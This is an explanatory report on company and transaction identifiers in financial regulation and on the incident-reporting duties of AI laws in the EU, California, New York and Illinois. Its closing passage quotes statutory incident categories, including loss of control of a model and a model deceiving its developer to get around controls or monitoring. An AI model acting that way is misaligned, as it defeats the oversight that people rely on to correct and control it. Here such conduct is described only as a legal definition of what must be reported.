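The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but it imposes no duty on any company. Seven of the nine agencies must write their own rules, which have to take effect within two years of the joint rule. Each can adapt the standards, use a different identifier where the LEI is not feasible, ask for an LEI only from entities that have one, or accept lapsed codes. The agencies published no estimate of costs and benefits because, they said, the effects depend on what each agency decides later. A company therefore cannot yet tell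 from the joint rule whether it will need an LEI.

The SEC's own register still contains few LEIs. Tesseract Academy downloaded it in August 2026 and found 981,355 entity records, each with a field for an LEI. Only 773 of those fields were filled in, and 106 of the entries were not valid codes. The invalid entries included telephone numbers and 35 instances of "N/A". Apple's LEI field was blank, although Apple has had an LEI since 2012. In one quarter, 1,973 funds gave the SEC their LEIs on other forms, but the register showed only 12 of those codes.

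Many of the errors were avoidable. One fund's reports to the SEC gave its LEI with the digit 1 in place of the letter I, and the SEC would have caught the mistake if it had tested the check digits. Requiring firms to report a code does little good if the authority that receives it neither checks it nor copies it to its other databases.

### Cross-border payments

A payment between countries often passes through several banks, because the payer's bank may have no account with the payee's bank. Banks in between, called correspondents, hold accounts for other banks and forward the money. Each has to check the names in the payment message against sanctions lists and look for signs of money laundering, usually without knowing the payer or the payee. An LEI in the message would show which company a name refers to.

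The Financial Stability Board reported in 2019 that international standard-setters had recommended the LEI for correspondent banking but left it optional and set no timetable. The peer review's tally of rules by area has 36 entries for securities regulation and 21 for derivatives, but only one for payment services, in the EU. The board promised to promote the LEI option in payment messages, partly in the hope of slowing the decline in correspondent banking relationships.

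Voluntary use is especially difficult here because a payment has two ends. Take the large bank's figures for its customers in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. If customers with and without codes were equally likely to pay each other, both parties would have an LEI in about 3 percent of payments between the two regions:

$$0.69 \times 0.04 \approx 0.028$$

Companies that trade internationally are more likely to have codes, so the true share is probably higher. But a bank that still has to match names for most of its payments saves little by using codes for the rest. A mandate could raise the share, but many small importers and exporters that have never traded a derivative or a bond would then have to pay for a code every year.

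## Recording which company owns which

If every Lehman company had had an LEI in 2008, banks could have sorted their contracts by company, but the codes alone would not have shown which companies belonged to the group.

LEI issuers began collecting parent data in May 2017, under a policy the ROC published in 2016. An entity applying for or renewing a code must name its parent companies or give a permitted reason for not naming them, and the issuer publishes the answer.

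### What counts as a parent

An entity reports its direct parent and its ultimate parent. Both are defined using consolidated accounts, in which a company adds the assets, debts and income of its subsidiaries to its own, as if they were one business. The direct parent is the lowest company in the chain that consolidates the entity, and the ultimate parent is the highest. If a French car maker consolidates a Spanish company, which consolidates a Portuguese dealer, the dealer's direct parent is the Spanish company and its ultimate parent is the French one.

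A test based on the percentage of shares would have been simpler, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose Company P owns 60 percent of Company Q, and Q owns 60 percent of Company R. P can outvote the other shareholders of Q and, through Q, those of R. But P's economic share of R is only 36 percent:

$$0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36$$

A rule based on an overall stake of more than half would miss this link. An investor with 40 percent may also control a company if the other shareholders are small and scattered. Accounting standards already cover such cases, because they generally require a company to consolidate the businesses it controls, whatever its stake.

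GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* summarises the ROC's reasons for using these standards. The standards cover manufacturers as well as banks, and outside auditors regularly review how companies apply them. The international and American standards had also become more alike, so a parent company in Frankfurt and one in New York would use similar rules to decide which companies belong to their groups.

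The ROC acknowledged that accounting standards have a different purpose. They inform investors about a business that is expected to keep operating, whereas a supervisor may need to know what happens when it fails. In the 2019 peer review, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Financial Stability Board that information about control would be more useful than information about consolidation, though harder to collect. The United States also noted that the data did not capture joint ventures or companies that share directors. Any rule that treats a group as one company, including the AI laws that count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, needs a test such as control or consolidation to decide which companies belong to the group.

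### Reasons for naming no parent

GLEIF's *Reporting Exceptions Format Version 2.1* (2021) allows five reasons. GLEIF's statistics sort them into three groups.

| Reason | Example | Group in the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| People control the entity, with no consolidating company in between | A family firm | No parent |
| The controlling entity does not have to prepare consolidated accounts | A company that belongs to a government body | No parent |
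| No known person controls the entity | A listed company with scattered shareholders | No parent |
| The parent has no LEI | A subsidiary whose parent does not want a code | Parent without an LEI |
| The relationship is not public | A subsidiary whose parent refuses consent | Non-public |

An entity that gives one of these reasons does not have to identify who owns it. The published exception contains the entity's own LEI, the type of parent, the reason and sometimes a reference to a law. It has no field for the parent's name, so a company can disclose that it has a parent without naming it.

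The ROC tried to fill this gap with a pilot that collected details of parents without LEIs and gave them provisional codes, which only the authorities could see. According to A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee of the LEI Revises Policy on Level 2 Data*, the pilot roughly doubled the information regulators had on parents. But the ROC ended it in 2021 because it judged that removing duplicates and correcting other errors would cost more than the data were worth.

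The option to keep a relationship private is more contentious. In 2019 the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, called the spread of opt-outs the biggest obstacle to better parent data and wanted the ROC to allow fewer of them. Two years later, the ROC merged five opt-outs into the single "non-public" reason. The five covered legal obstacles, binding commitments such as contracts, lack of consent, harm from disclosure, and cases where the entity could not rule out such harm. Entities could still refuse on any of these grounds, but users can no longer tell whether the law prevented disclosure or the parent did not consent.

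### A group of five companies

A hypothetical group of companies shows which ownership links get recorded. Ms Rossi owns Company A, which owns B and E. B owns C, and C owns D. Every company that has subsidiaries prepares consolidated accounts, and every company except C has an LEI.

| Company | Real direct owner | Direct parent in the data | Ultimate parent in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ms Rossi | None: people control the entity | None: people control the entity |
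| B | A | A | A |
| C | B | No record | No record |
| D | C | None: the parent has no LEI | A |
| E | A | A | A |

A bank that has contracts with A, B, D and E can find out that they belong to the same group and add up its exposure. It cannot find C, which has no record. If B failed, a supervisor could not tell from the data that D was an indirect subsidiary of B, because D's only recorded link is to A. The data also omit Ms Rossi. If she owned a second group, its top company would give the same reason as A, and nothing in the data would connect the two groups.

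The damage is greater if the company without an LEI is at the top. If C had an LEI and A did not, B, C and D would still form a chain, but B and E would each report an unnamed parent without an LEI. E would then appear unconnected to the other companies.

### What the data contain

In mid-2026, according to GLEIF, few entities named a parent.

| Answer | Direct parent | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
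| Parent with an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| Parent without an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| No parent under the definition | 89% | 88% |
| Non-public | 3% | 4% |

Most of the recorded groups are tiny. About 51,600 companies appear as direct parents, and about 34,200 of them have only one recorded subsidiary.

The 89 percent includes entities that are not independent, such as Company A in the example, which heads a group of five. It would also include every top company that Ms Rossi owned. Others in the figure have owners that do not have to consolidate them, as with some companies that belong to investment funds or governments. Many of the other answers may well be correct, since a family firm that needs an LEI to borrow from an Indian bank or buy shares through a European broker often has no parent company.

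GLEIF does not publish a current breakdown of the "no parent" answers. The Financial Stability Board calculated a breakdown for ultimate parents from the January 2019 file, as shares of all current and lapsed codes.

| Country | People control it | Controlling entity does not consolidate | No known controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7% | 8% | 64% |
| India | 54% | 10% | 5% |
| Italy | 39% | 11% | 27% |
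| Japan | 1% | 6% | 81% |
| Netherlands | 0% | 78% | 1% |
| Spain | 1% | 84% | 3% |
| All members of the board | 19% | 28% | 22% |

Differences in ownership are unlikely to explain this table. Germany and the Netherlands both have many family firms, yet the data contain almost no Dutch entities controlled by people. More likely, applicants in each country, or the issuers that help them with the form, habitually choose one answer. The Financial Stability Board did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the reason given on a record may reflect the issuer's procedures more than the company's ownership.

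Nor can users see how well an issuer checked an exception. For a link to a named parent, the record must show whether the issuer confirmed it and what kind of document it used, such as filed accounts or a contract. The format for exceptions has no such fields. Of the links to direct parents in mid-2026, issuers had fully corroborated 51.2 percent and partly corroborated 6.2 percent. For the other 42.6 percent, the entity was the only source. If those rates apply to the 4 percent of entities that named a direct parent with an LEI, only about 2 percent of all entities have a fully corroborated one:

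$$0.04 \times 0.512 \approx 0.02$$

GLEIF counts an entity's parent information as complete even if the entity names no parent, provided it gives a permitted reason. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026), which covers August, lists 3,210,747 records, or 94 percent, with "complete parent information", but only 141,155, about 4 percent, had a parent relationship.

The regulators in the 2019 review were less satisfied, and twelve respondents said the parent data did not meet their needs. Hong Kong said only 10 to 20 percent of the entities relevant to its rules reported any relationships, and Italy said the data became less reliable when a parent had no LEI. Fifteen jurisdictions still listed parent information among the benefits of the system. At that time, 6.2 percent of entities in the board's member jurisdictions named an ultimate parent, somewhat more than the worldwide share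 in 2026.

### Errors and missing links

Peixoto, a network scientist, has turned GLEIF's file of 1 October 2026 into a public dataset. Each entity is a point in a network, and 170,510 links run from subsidiaries to their parents. In 89,676 of these links, the same company is both the direct and the ultimate parent.

Obvious errors are rare. Four entities are listed as their own parents, which makes no sense under the definition. Reporting the percentage that the parent holds is optional, and only 20,579 links, about 12 percent, include it. In a few cases it is above 100. The GLEIF (2025) data dictionary describes the field as a positive or negative decimal number, which allows impossible values.

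GLEIF's file also covers funds and foreign branches. Across all types of relationship, 3,223 records connect an entity to itself, almost all of them outside the parent data. These records look wrong, but some may correctly describe funds that manage themselves, which the rules allow.

GLEIF automatically checks the links for circular chains and tests whether a company and its direct parent lead to the same ultimate parent, according to Manolova, who heads GLEIF's data quality team. In November 2025 GLEIF added checks for parents whose legal form would prevent them from consolidating other companies. Such checks can only find contradictions between records, so they miss any subsidiary that nobody has reported. Peixoto's network also leaves out the exceptions, so a user would find neither a direct parent for Company D nor the reason it was missing.

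Annual reports could fill some of the gaps, because many large companies list their subsidiaries in the notes to their accounts. GLEIF now uses language models to extract these lists. According to Manolova, a model looks for possible subsidiaries, checks its results for omissions and mistakes, and produces a standard list with page references. Staff can compare this with a manually compiled list. In a pilot, the automatic method found about as many subsidiaries as manual review, often including some that reviewers had missed. GLEIF uses the results to confirm existing links or to prompt corrections between yearly renewals.

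This should help most with listed groups that publish detailed reports. It would reveal little about a private group like Ms Rossi's. The LEI data also cannot link a subsidiary named in an annual report to its parent until the subsidiary has a code.

The ROC and GLEIF also ran a survey, *User Survey on Level 2 Data*, to inform possible proposals on coverage and quality. About 70 percent of respondents said they used the data, and nearly 85 percent considered their quality good. These figures do not contradict the regulators' complaints, because people who answer a survey about parent data probably use the data more than most.

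### Registers of the people behind companies

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, usually through a stake of about a quarter or more. Governments keep registers of beneficial owners mainly to fight money laundering and tax evasion. Open Ownership's *Updating our mapping of GLEIF data to BODS* explains that parent data cannot serve this purpose because they do not identify the people at the end of the ownership chain. Open Ownership, a non-profit that promotes such registers, is working with GLEIF and the sanctions database OpenSanctions to link the different kinds of data.

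In 2018 the European Union required its member states to open their registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022, after a company and an individual challenged Luxembourg's register. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some intrusion into owners' private lives, but found that public access went beyond what was strictly necessary. Anyone could use a register to work out a person's wealth and investments, and once strangers had copied the data, the owner could do little to prevent abuse. The individual in the case had warned of kidnapping and extortion. Luxembourg and the Netherlands suspended public access within days of the ruling.

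Supporters of open registers reply that the authorities cannot check millions of entries themselves, and that journalists, researchers and business partners find false ones. They add that the 2018 rules already let governments hide the details of owners in danger. The court found this safeguard insufficient, but it recognised that journalists and civil society groups that work against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive requires member states to give them access by July 2026. The general public no longer has the automatic access it had under the 2018 rules.

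Public access to the British register did not prevent gaps in its ownership records, but it allowed outsiders to measure them. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) analysed data on 4.2 million active companies, after removing 282 entries in which a company was listed as its own owner. It searched the register for parents and subsidiaries that appeared in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The register connected 1,007 subsidiaries to their parents, in one case through 11 companies in between. For another 355 relationships, the subsidiary was in the register but no chain of ownership led to its parent.

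The United States chose a confidential database, mainly for law enforcement. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, an estimated 32 million companies were to report their beneficial owners, starting in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out American owners.

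The Treasury said it made the change to reduce the burden on small businesses. Opponents had also argued in court that the law forced people to give the government personal information without any suspicion of a crime. The American database is confidential, so the European court's objection to public access does not apply to it, and the American dispute was about whether the government itself should have the names. Supporters of the original rule see a loophole in the exemption, since a foreign owner can avoid reporting by forming a new company in Delaware instead of registering an existing foreign one.

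## Why derivatives reports needed more than a company code

LEIs and parent data identify the parties to a contract but not the contract itself. Regulators learned how much this matters after G20 leaders agreed in 2009 that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories. An over-the-counter derivative is one that two parties arrange directly, as AIG and its customers did, rather than on an exchange. A trade repository is a central database that stores reports of these contracts for the authorities.

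The leaders wanted regulators to see risks building up and to catch market abuse, but they did not agree on a common form for the reports. Each country wrote its own rules. According to FSB (2014), 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions had opened or announced plans to open by September 2014. By February 2017 there were about 26 in 16 jurisdictions.

That second count comes from CPMI-IOSCO's *Harmonisation of the Unique Transaction Identifier* (2017), written by two international committees, one of central banks and one of securities regulators. The paper lists several differences between national rules. Countries defined "over-the-counter" differently. Some, including the EU's members, required both parties to report a contract, while others, including the United States, required only one.

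### One swap in two repositories

In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on an agreed sum, called the notional amount, which neither pays to the other. Suppose a New York bank agrees to pay a Paris bank 3 percent a year on $100 million for five years, and the Paris bank agrees to pay a market interest rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 2.5 percent, the New York bank owes the difference, $500,000 for the year.

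The New York bank reports the swap to an American repository and the Paris bank reports it to a European one. Before common standards existed, the two reports might have looked like this (the entries are invented).

| | American repository | European repository |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | LEIs of both banks | LEIs of both banks |
| Trade number | NYB20418 | 770932FR |
| Product | Fixed-float swap | Plain interest rate swap |
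| Notional amount | One field: $100 million | Two fields, one for each party's payments: $100 million and $100 million |

A regulator who had both files and added up the notional fields would get $300 million. One who knew about the double field would still count two swaps, worth $200 million in total.

LEIs cannot show whether two similar reports describe the same contract, because two large banks may agree several swaps of the same size on the same day. An analyst who finds two such reports risks either deleting a real contract or counting one contract twice. The FSB's *Proposed governance arrangements for the unique transaction identifier (UTI)* (2017) gives two common causes of double counting: both parties report the trade, or the reports go to more than one repository.

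Where both parties must report, repositories can also compare the two reports to find mistakes. A repository first has to pair the reports, which is difficult if the parties use different trade numbers. It then has to check whether the details match, and our two banks' reports would fail that check even though both banks filled in their forms correctly.

### Three standards for the same contract

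The FSB concluded in 2014 that regulators could not combine data from different repositories without the LEI and two more codes, one for the transaction and one for the product. It asked the two committees to write guidance on these codes and on the other important items in a report. The committees set up a working group that November.

| Standard | Effect on the two reports |
|---|---|
| Unique transaction identifier (UTI) | Both contain the same trade code, so an analyst can tell that they describe one swap |
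| Unique product identifier (UPI) | Both contain the same product code, so the swap falls into the same category in both files |
| Critical data elements | Both use the same definition and format for the notional amount and other details |

A UTI consists of the LEI of whoever creates it, followed by a value of up to 32 characters that the creator chooses and must never reuse. Two creators can choose the same value without causing a clash, because their LEIs differ. The committees decided against check digits, so a computer cannot detect a typing error in the second part as it can in an LEI.

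The swap keeps its UTI if its value changes, someone corrects an error in the report, or the parties end it early, but it needs a new one if either party changes. This often happens soon after a trade, because many banks pass their swaps to a central counterparty, a company that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. The swap between New York and Paris would become two swaps with separate UTIs, each with the central counterparty on one side. Most commenters preferred to record the link to the old contract in a separate field, and the committees left the details for later.

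The UPI identifies a type of contract, as CPMI-IOSCO's *Harmonisation of the Unique Product Identifier* explains. All dollar swaps with the same structure and market interest rate can share a UPI, regardless of their size or parties. Regulators can therefore use it to add up one type of contract across repositories that used different names for it. Unlike the LEI, the UPI has a single issuer, the Derivatives Service Bureau.

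The critical data elements are a list of the other items regulators need, such as the notional amount, the dates and the contract's current value. The list gives a definition, a format and the permitted values for each item. Without it, two reports with the same UTI could still contain different notional amounts, and an analyst could not tell whether one bank had made a mistake or the two forms defined the amount differently.

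### Who creates the transaction code

A UTI works only if both banks use the same one, so exactly one party has to create it and send it to the other in time. Nothing about a trade determines who that should be. (The same would be true of an AI incident that both a developer and its customer had to report.)

The committees considered having one central body issue every code, but they doubted that it could handle the volume, and nobody who responded to their consultation could suggest a suitable body. They also asked whether both parties could use a formula to work out the same code independently, but nobody supplied a formula that met their requirements.

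The remaining option was a rule for which firm creates the code for a trade. Countries already had conflicting rules on who reports a trade and by when, and the committees had no mandate to change them. Firms that traded in several countries wanted one rule everywhere. Regulators needed a rule they could enforce, which favoured giving the job to firms they supervised. The code also had to exist before the earliest reporting deadline.

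The resulting guidance has 13 steps. For a swap that two banks in different jurisdictions arrange directly, they work roughly like this:

1. If a central counterparty is a party to the swap, it creates the code. If not, the job goes to a party that is acting as a member of a central counterparty, or else to the trading platform, if the banks used one.
2. If none of these applies, the banks check whether one jurisdiction has an earlier reporting deadline. If so, they follow its rules on who creates the code.
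3. If the deadlines are the same, the banks follow any agreement between them.
4. Without an agreement, the electronic service that confirms the trade creates the code, if there is one and it is able and willing to.
5. If that fails, and both reports go to a single repository, the repository can do it.
6. As a last resort, the banks reverse the characters of their LEIs and sort them. The bank that comes first creates the code.

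If the New York bank's LEI ended in 63 and the Paris bank's in 47, the reversed codes would begin with 36 and 74, so the New York bank would create the UTI. Reversing the codes probably spreads the work more evenly. An LEI starts with its issuer's prefix, so without the reversal the job would keep going to customers of the same few issuers.

The committees said the steps would cover most cases but not all. They also accepted some loss of privacy. If one of the parties creates the UTI, it contains that party's LEI, so anyone who sees the UTI published can identify the party. The committees advised authorities to think carefully before publishing UTIs.

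### From the 2009 pledge to the new national rules

Once the committees had published their guidance, national regulators had to write it into their own rules, which took longer than producing it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | G20 leaders agree that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives |
| 2012 | American firms begin to report swaps |
| 2014 | EU firms begin to report; the FSB calls for common codes |
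| February 2017 | Guidance on the UTI |
| September 2017 | Guidance on the UPI |
| April 2018 | Guidance on critical data elements |
| October 2020 | The ROC takes over the governance of all three standards |
| December 2022 | The CFTC's revised rules take effect in the United States, with the UPI to follow in January 2024 |
| April 2024 | Revised rules take effect in Japan and the EU |
| September and October 2024 | The United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore follow |

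In October 2021 the IMF and FSB still expected economies to introduce the two codes by the third quarter of 2022. The CFTC began requiring the UTI shortly after that date and the UPI about 16 months after it. The EU missed the date by a year and a half.

The ROC now oversees the transaction code (UTI), the product code and the critical data elements as well as the LEI. The codes depend on one another, since a UTI contains an LEI, and a single committee can check that a change to one standard does not disrupt another. The ROC cannot make a country adopt any of these standards.

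### How accurate the reports are

By 2019 almost every reporting firm had an LEI, so missing company codes were no longer the main problem in derivatives data. But the EU's matching rate was only 40 percent, according to data that Risk.net, a trade publication, obtained through a freedom of information request. According to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*, this was probably the first official rate ESMA had disclosed since the reporting rules began in 2014. Some people in the industry had feared an even lower figure.

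The article questioned whether two-sided reporting was worthwhile. Requiring both parties to report means more firms must file, and if most pairs of reports disagree, regulators do not know which to believe. But regulators can find these disagreements only by comparing the two reports. If only one party reports, a mistake can go unnoticed.

ESMA now publishes more detailed figures in its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). The EU's repositories hold about 35 million records of open contracts and receive 53 million new or updated records a day. ESMA says 184,000 parties had to report in 2025. The EU's 2024 rules introduced a common file format for all repositories, along with the UPI for contracts without a securities code. The table shows the share of records with each problem, as read from ESMA's charts.

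| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching pair of reports for an open trade | About 30% | 10–12% |
| Out-of-date value | 25% | Under 5% |
| Missing value | Below its later peak of over 25% | About 10% |
| Blank or implausible end date | About 11% | About 2% |

The first row covers open trades that should have reports from both sides but do not. ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) defines this test. The row is not comparable with the earlier 40 percent, because two reports can be paired and still disagree about the details.

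Part of the improvement is a recovery from the change of rules. *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*, an article by Cappitech, which sells reporting software, notes that repositories found errors in 20 percent of records when the new rules began, compared with 1.4 percent before. The figure later fell to between 1 and 2.5 percent. Because the table starts in mid-2024, when the data were unusually bad, it exaggerates how much better they are now than under the old rules.

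The missing values matter most for measuring risk. The notional amount of the swap between New York and Paris is $100 million, but neither bank can lose nearly that much. A bank's loss if the other failed would depend on the contract's current value, the $V$ in the formula for exposure to Lehman. If the 10 percent applies to all open records, about 3.5 million of them are missing a value.

ESMA and the national regulators also pursue individual firms. In late 2024, 18 national regulators were asked to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems. ESMA attributes this largely to the regulators' intervention, but it had no comparison group, and other firms were also getting used to the new rules. EU regulators imposed only one fine for breaches of the derivatives reporting rules in 2024, of €90,000.

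Firms may also have to report the same trade under separate EU rules on derivatives and market abuse. In June 2025 ESMA asked for views on removing the duplication, possibly by having firms report each trade only once. It planned to publish its conclusions in 2026.

### Using the reports to measure exposures

One ESMA study examined sterling funds that use liability-driven investment, a strategy that protects pension schemes against falling interest rates, partly through swaps. When British interest rates jumped in September 2022, such funds had to find collateral so quickly that the Bank of England bought government bonds to calm the market.

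ESMA's staff combined the derivatives reports with data on the funds and on their borrowing against securities. They recalculated the value of each swap under several hypothetical rises in interest rates and estimated how much collateral the funds would have to hand over.

The calculation for one swap is simple. Suppose a fund receives a fixed 2 percent a year on £100 million for ten more years, and the market rate for such swaps rises to 3 percent. The fund now receives £1 million a year less than it would from a new swap. Discounting the future payments at 3 percent gives the loss in millions of pounds:

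$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{1}{1.03^t} \approx 8.5$$

The fund would have to hand over about £8.5 million. Comparing the total for all its swaps with its cash and bonds shows whether it could pay. The calculation for each swap needs the notional amount, the fixed rate and the end date, so it can't be done from a report with a blank end date.

ESMA published part of this work in 2025. Its annual report describes only the method, but it gives a finding from another analysis of the same data. EU law requires firms whose positions in over-the-counter derivatives exceed certain thresholds to use central counterparties for some contracts, and ESMA was revising those thresholds. It calculated each firm's positions, counted how many firms exceeded the current and proposed thresholds, and simulated the effects. The proposed thresholds would apply to only some firms but would still cover the largest share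 of the notional amount. ESMA could not have tested this before changing the rule without data on both large and small firms.

National regulators monitored the data almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. The European Central Bank also uses the reports to study how risk is concentrated among banks and other financial firms, but ESMA's report calls problems with data quality "a significant impediment" to that work.

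### Hidden names and foreign regulators

Some countries' secrecy laws prevent a bank from naming its customer in a report to a foreign repository. Regulators elsewhere have therefore let banks hide the name, a practice called masking. According to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018), Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the CFTC in the United States allowed masking that year.

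Masked trades made up only 3.4 percent of open trades in Singapore, 2.5 percent in Australia and 0.11 percent in the United States, but they made up 11 percent of open equity derivatives at one repository. The official figures may be too low. EU rules forbid masking, and EU authorities reported none, but banks told the FSB that they had masked customers' identities in reports under EU rules because of laws in 54 other jurisdictions.

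In most FSB member jurisdictions, a customer can solve the problem by giving permanent consent. Banks said new customers usually agree when they open an account, but customers who no longer trade have little reason to sign, and some governments' investment funds refuse. The FSB found a barrier in Mexico that consent could not remove. Saudi Arabia required its central bank's approval, and the position in China was unclear.

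A foreign regulator may be unable to see even a complete report. It can get access directly, through an electronic connection to the repository, or indirectly, by asking the regulator in the repository's home country. In 2018, nine FSB member countries and the EU either allowed only indirect access or set very demanding conditions for direct access.

The EU's conditions were strictest for countries with their own repositories, which needed an international agreement with the EU as well as a memorandum of understanding with ESMA. No such country applied. In 2019, the EU replaced the required agreement with a decision by the European Commission. The United States had required foreign authorities to cover any legal costs arising from sharing the data with them. Congress repealed that condition in December 2015, and the CFTC removed it from its rules in June 2018.

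Regulators may not use the access even if these conditions are removed. Only a minority of the repositories that allowed foreign access told the FSB that they had given a foreign authority a direct connection, and some said that no foreign authority had asked for one. One repository said it could connect a foreign regulator within weeks of a legal agreement, so technology was not the main obstacle there.

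Access inside the EU is also limited. ESMA and three other EU bodies can see all the reports, but the EU's energy regulator sees only contracts on energy and emission allowances, central banks see data related to their own currency or government debt, and national regulators see data on the firms and markets they supervise.

### No global pool

The FSB's 2014 study compared three ways to combine data from repositories around the world:

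- A central database could hold a copy of every report.
- A central index could find reports and retrieve them from the repositories when an authority needed them.
- Each authority could collect raw data from the repositories and combine them itself.

The FSB strongly preferred a central database or index. Authorities could already collect the data themselves, but the FSB found this would meet only part of their needs. It said a central system would need common codes, changes to national laws and an agreement on who would run it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), a law firm's summary, notes that the FSB did not want this work to wait for the codes.

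Many of the largest markets now use the codes, but there is still no global system for pooling derivatives reports. The International Data Hub pools data on a few dozen banks under an agreement among their supervisors. A global pool of derivatives reports would cover hundreds of thousands of parties, many of them in countries whose regulators are not part of any such agreement.

In the example, American regulators have the New York bank's report and European regulators have the Paris bank's. If the Paris bank made a second swap with a bank in Tokyo, the American regulators would have no report of it, although it could affect the Paris bank's ability to pay the New York bank. The shared UTI lets an analyst recognise that two reports describe the same swap, but only if someone is allowed to put both in the same database.

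## What AI reporting laws collect, and from whom

Two regulators with reports of the same swap can match them by its transaction code. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, but none of these laws prescribes a similar identifier for the developer, the model or the incident.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the Illinois law is largely modelled on the other two state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

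| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Training compute, in operations | Over $10^{25}$ | Over $10^{26}$ | Over $10^{26}$ | Over $10^{26}$ |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million with affiliates, for extra duties | Same as California | Same as California |
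| How the law identifies the developer | No code | No code, no register | Names and addresses in a filed statement | Filed statement, contents set by the state |
| How an incident report names the model | No code | Not a required item | Not a required item | Not a required item |
| Incident number | None | None | None | None |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
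| Who else may see it | Foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement, among others | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Same as California |

The Illinois column follows the bill as the state's Senate passed it, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### Who has to report

The three states count the computing power for the original training run and for later changes to the model. A developer that spends $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on the first run and $3 \times 10^{25}$ on later reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the line:

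$$8 \times 10^{25} + 3 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26}$$

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations is subject to the EU's rules but not to any of the state laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models.

The states also have a revenue test, under which a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. If a company that trains a model earns $200 million and a sister company that sells access to the model earns $400 million, their combined $600 million makes the first company a large developer. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control. The parent data in LEI records follow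 consolidated accounts, so they would show whether two companies are affiliates in many cases but not all.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report incidents.

New York also requires large developers to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the deadline is 1 January 2027. A small company that trains a very large model would have to report incidents to New York but would not appear in the state's register.

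According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the registration statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years
- for a listed company, only owners with at least 50 percent
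- three people whom the authorities can contact

This goes beyond an LEI record in one respect, because LEI parent data leave out the people who own a company. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever something material changes, and the state can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. An entity that lets its LEI lapse usually faces no penalty. New York will publish a list of registered developers without their contact details.

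The statute does not mention the LEI or any other company code. But it allows the department to ask for more information than the items above, so New York could add an LEI field to its form without new legislation. The Illinois bill gives its agency similar freedom over what its disclosure statement contains.

### What a report contains

The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires a reporting form with four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The copy of California's law on the legal website CounselStack lists the same four. Illinois's law also lists all four, but its rule on what a developer must disclose covers only the first three.

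These lists are minimums. A developer filing a report will presumably name itself and its model, but it can write "OpenAI", the full name of one subsidiary, or a project name that outsiders wouldn't recognize. California accepts reports through an online portal, where both developers and members of the public can file in confidence, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

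The other disclosures that states require do little to standardise model names. In Illinois, a developer that releases a model must publish a report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. The report does not have to include the model's name or version number, and developers do not have to publish one for models they use only internally. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes a little further by having signatories state which model was involved in an incident.

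In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticize the state laws for requiring little more than a date and a summary. They list questions such a report would leave unanswered, including what instructions the model had, how the company discovered the incident, how long that took, and whether there were earlier warnings. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to.

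The laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
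3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

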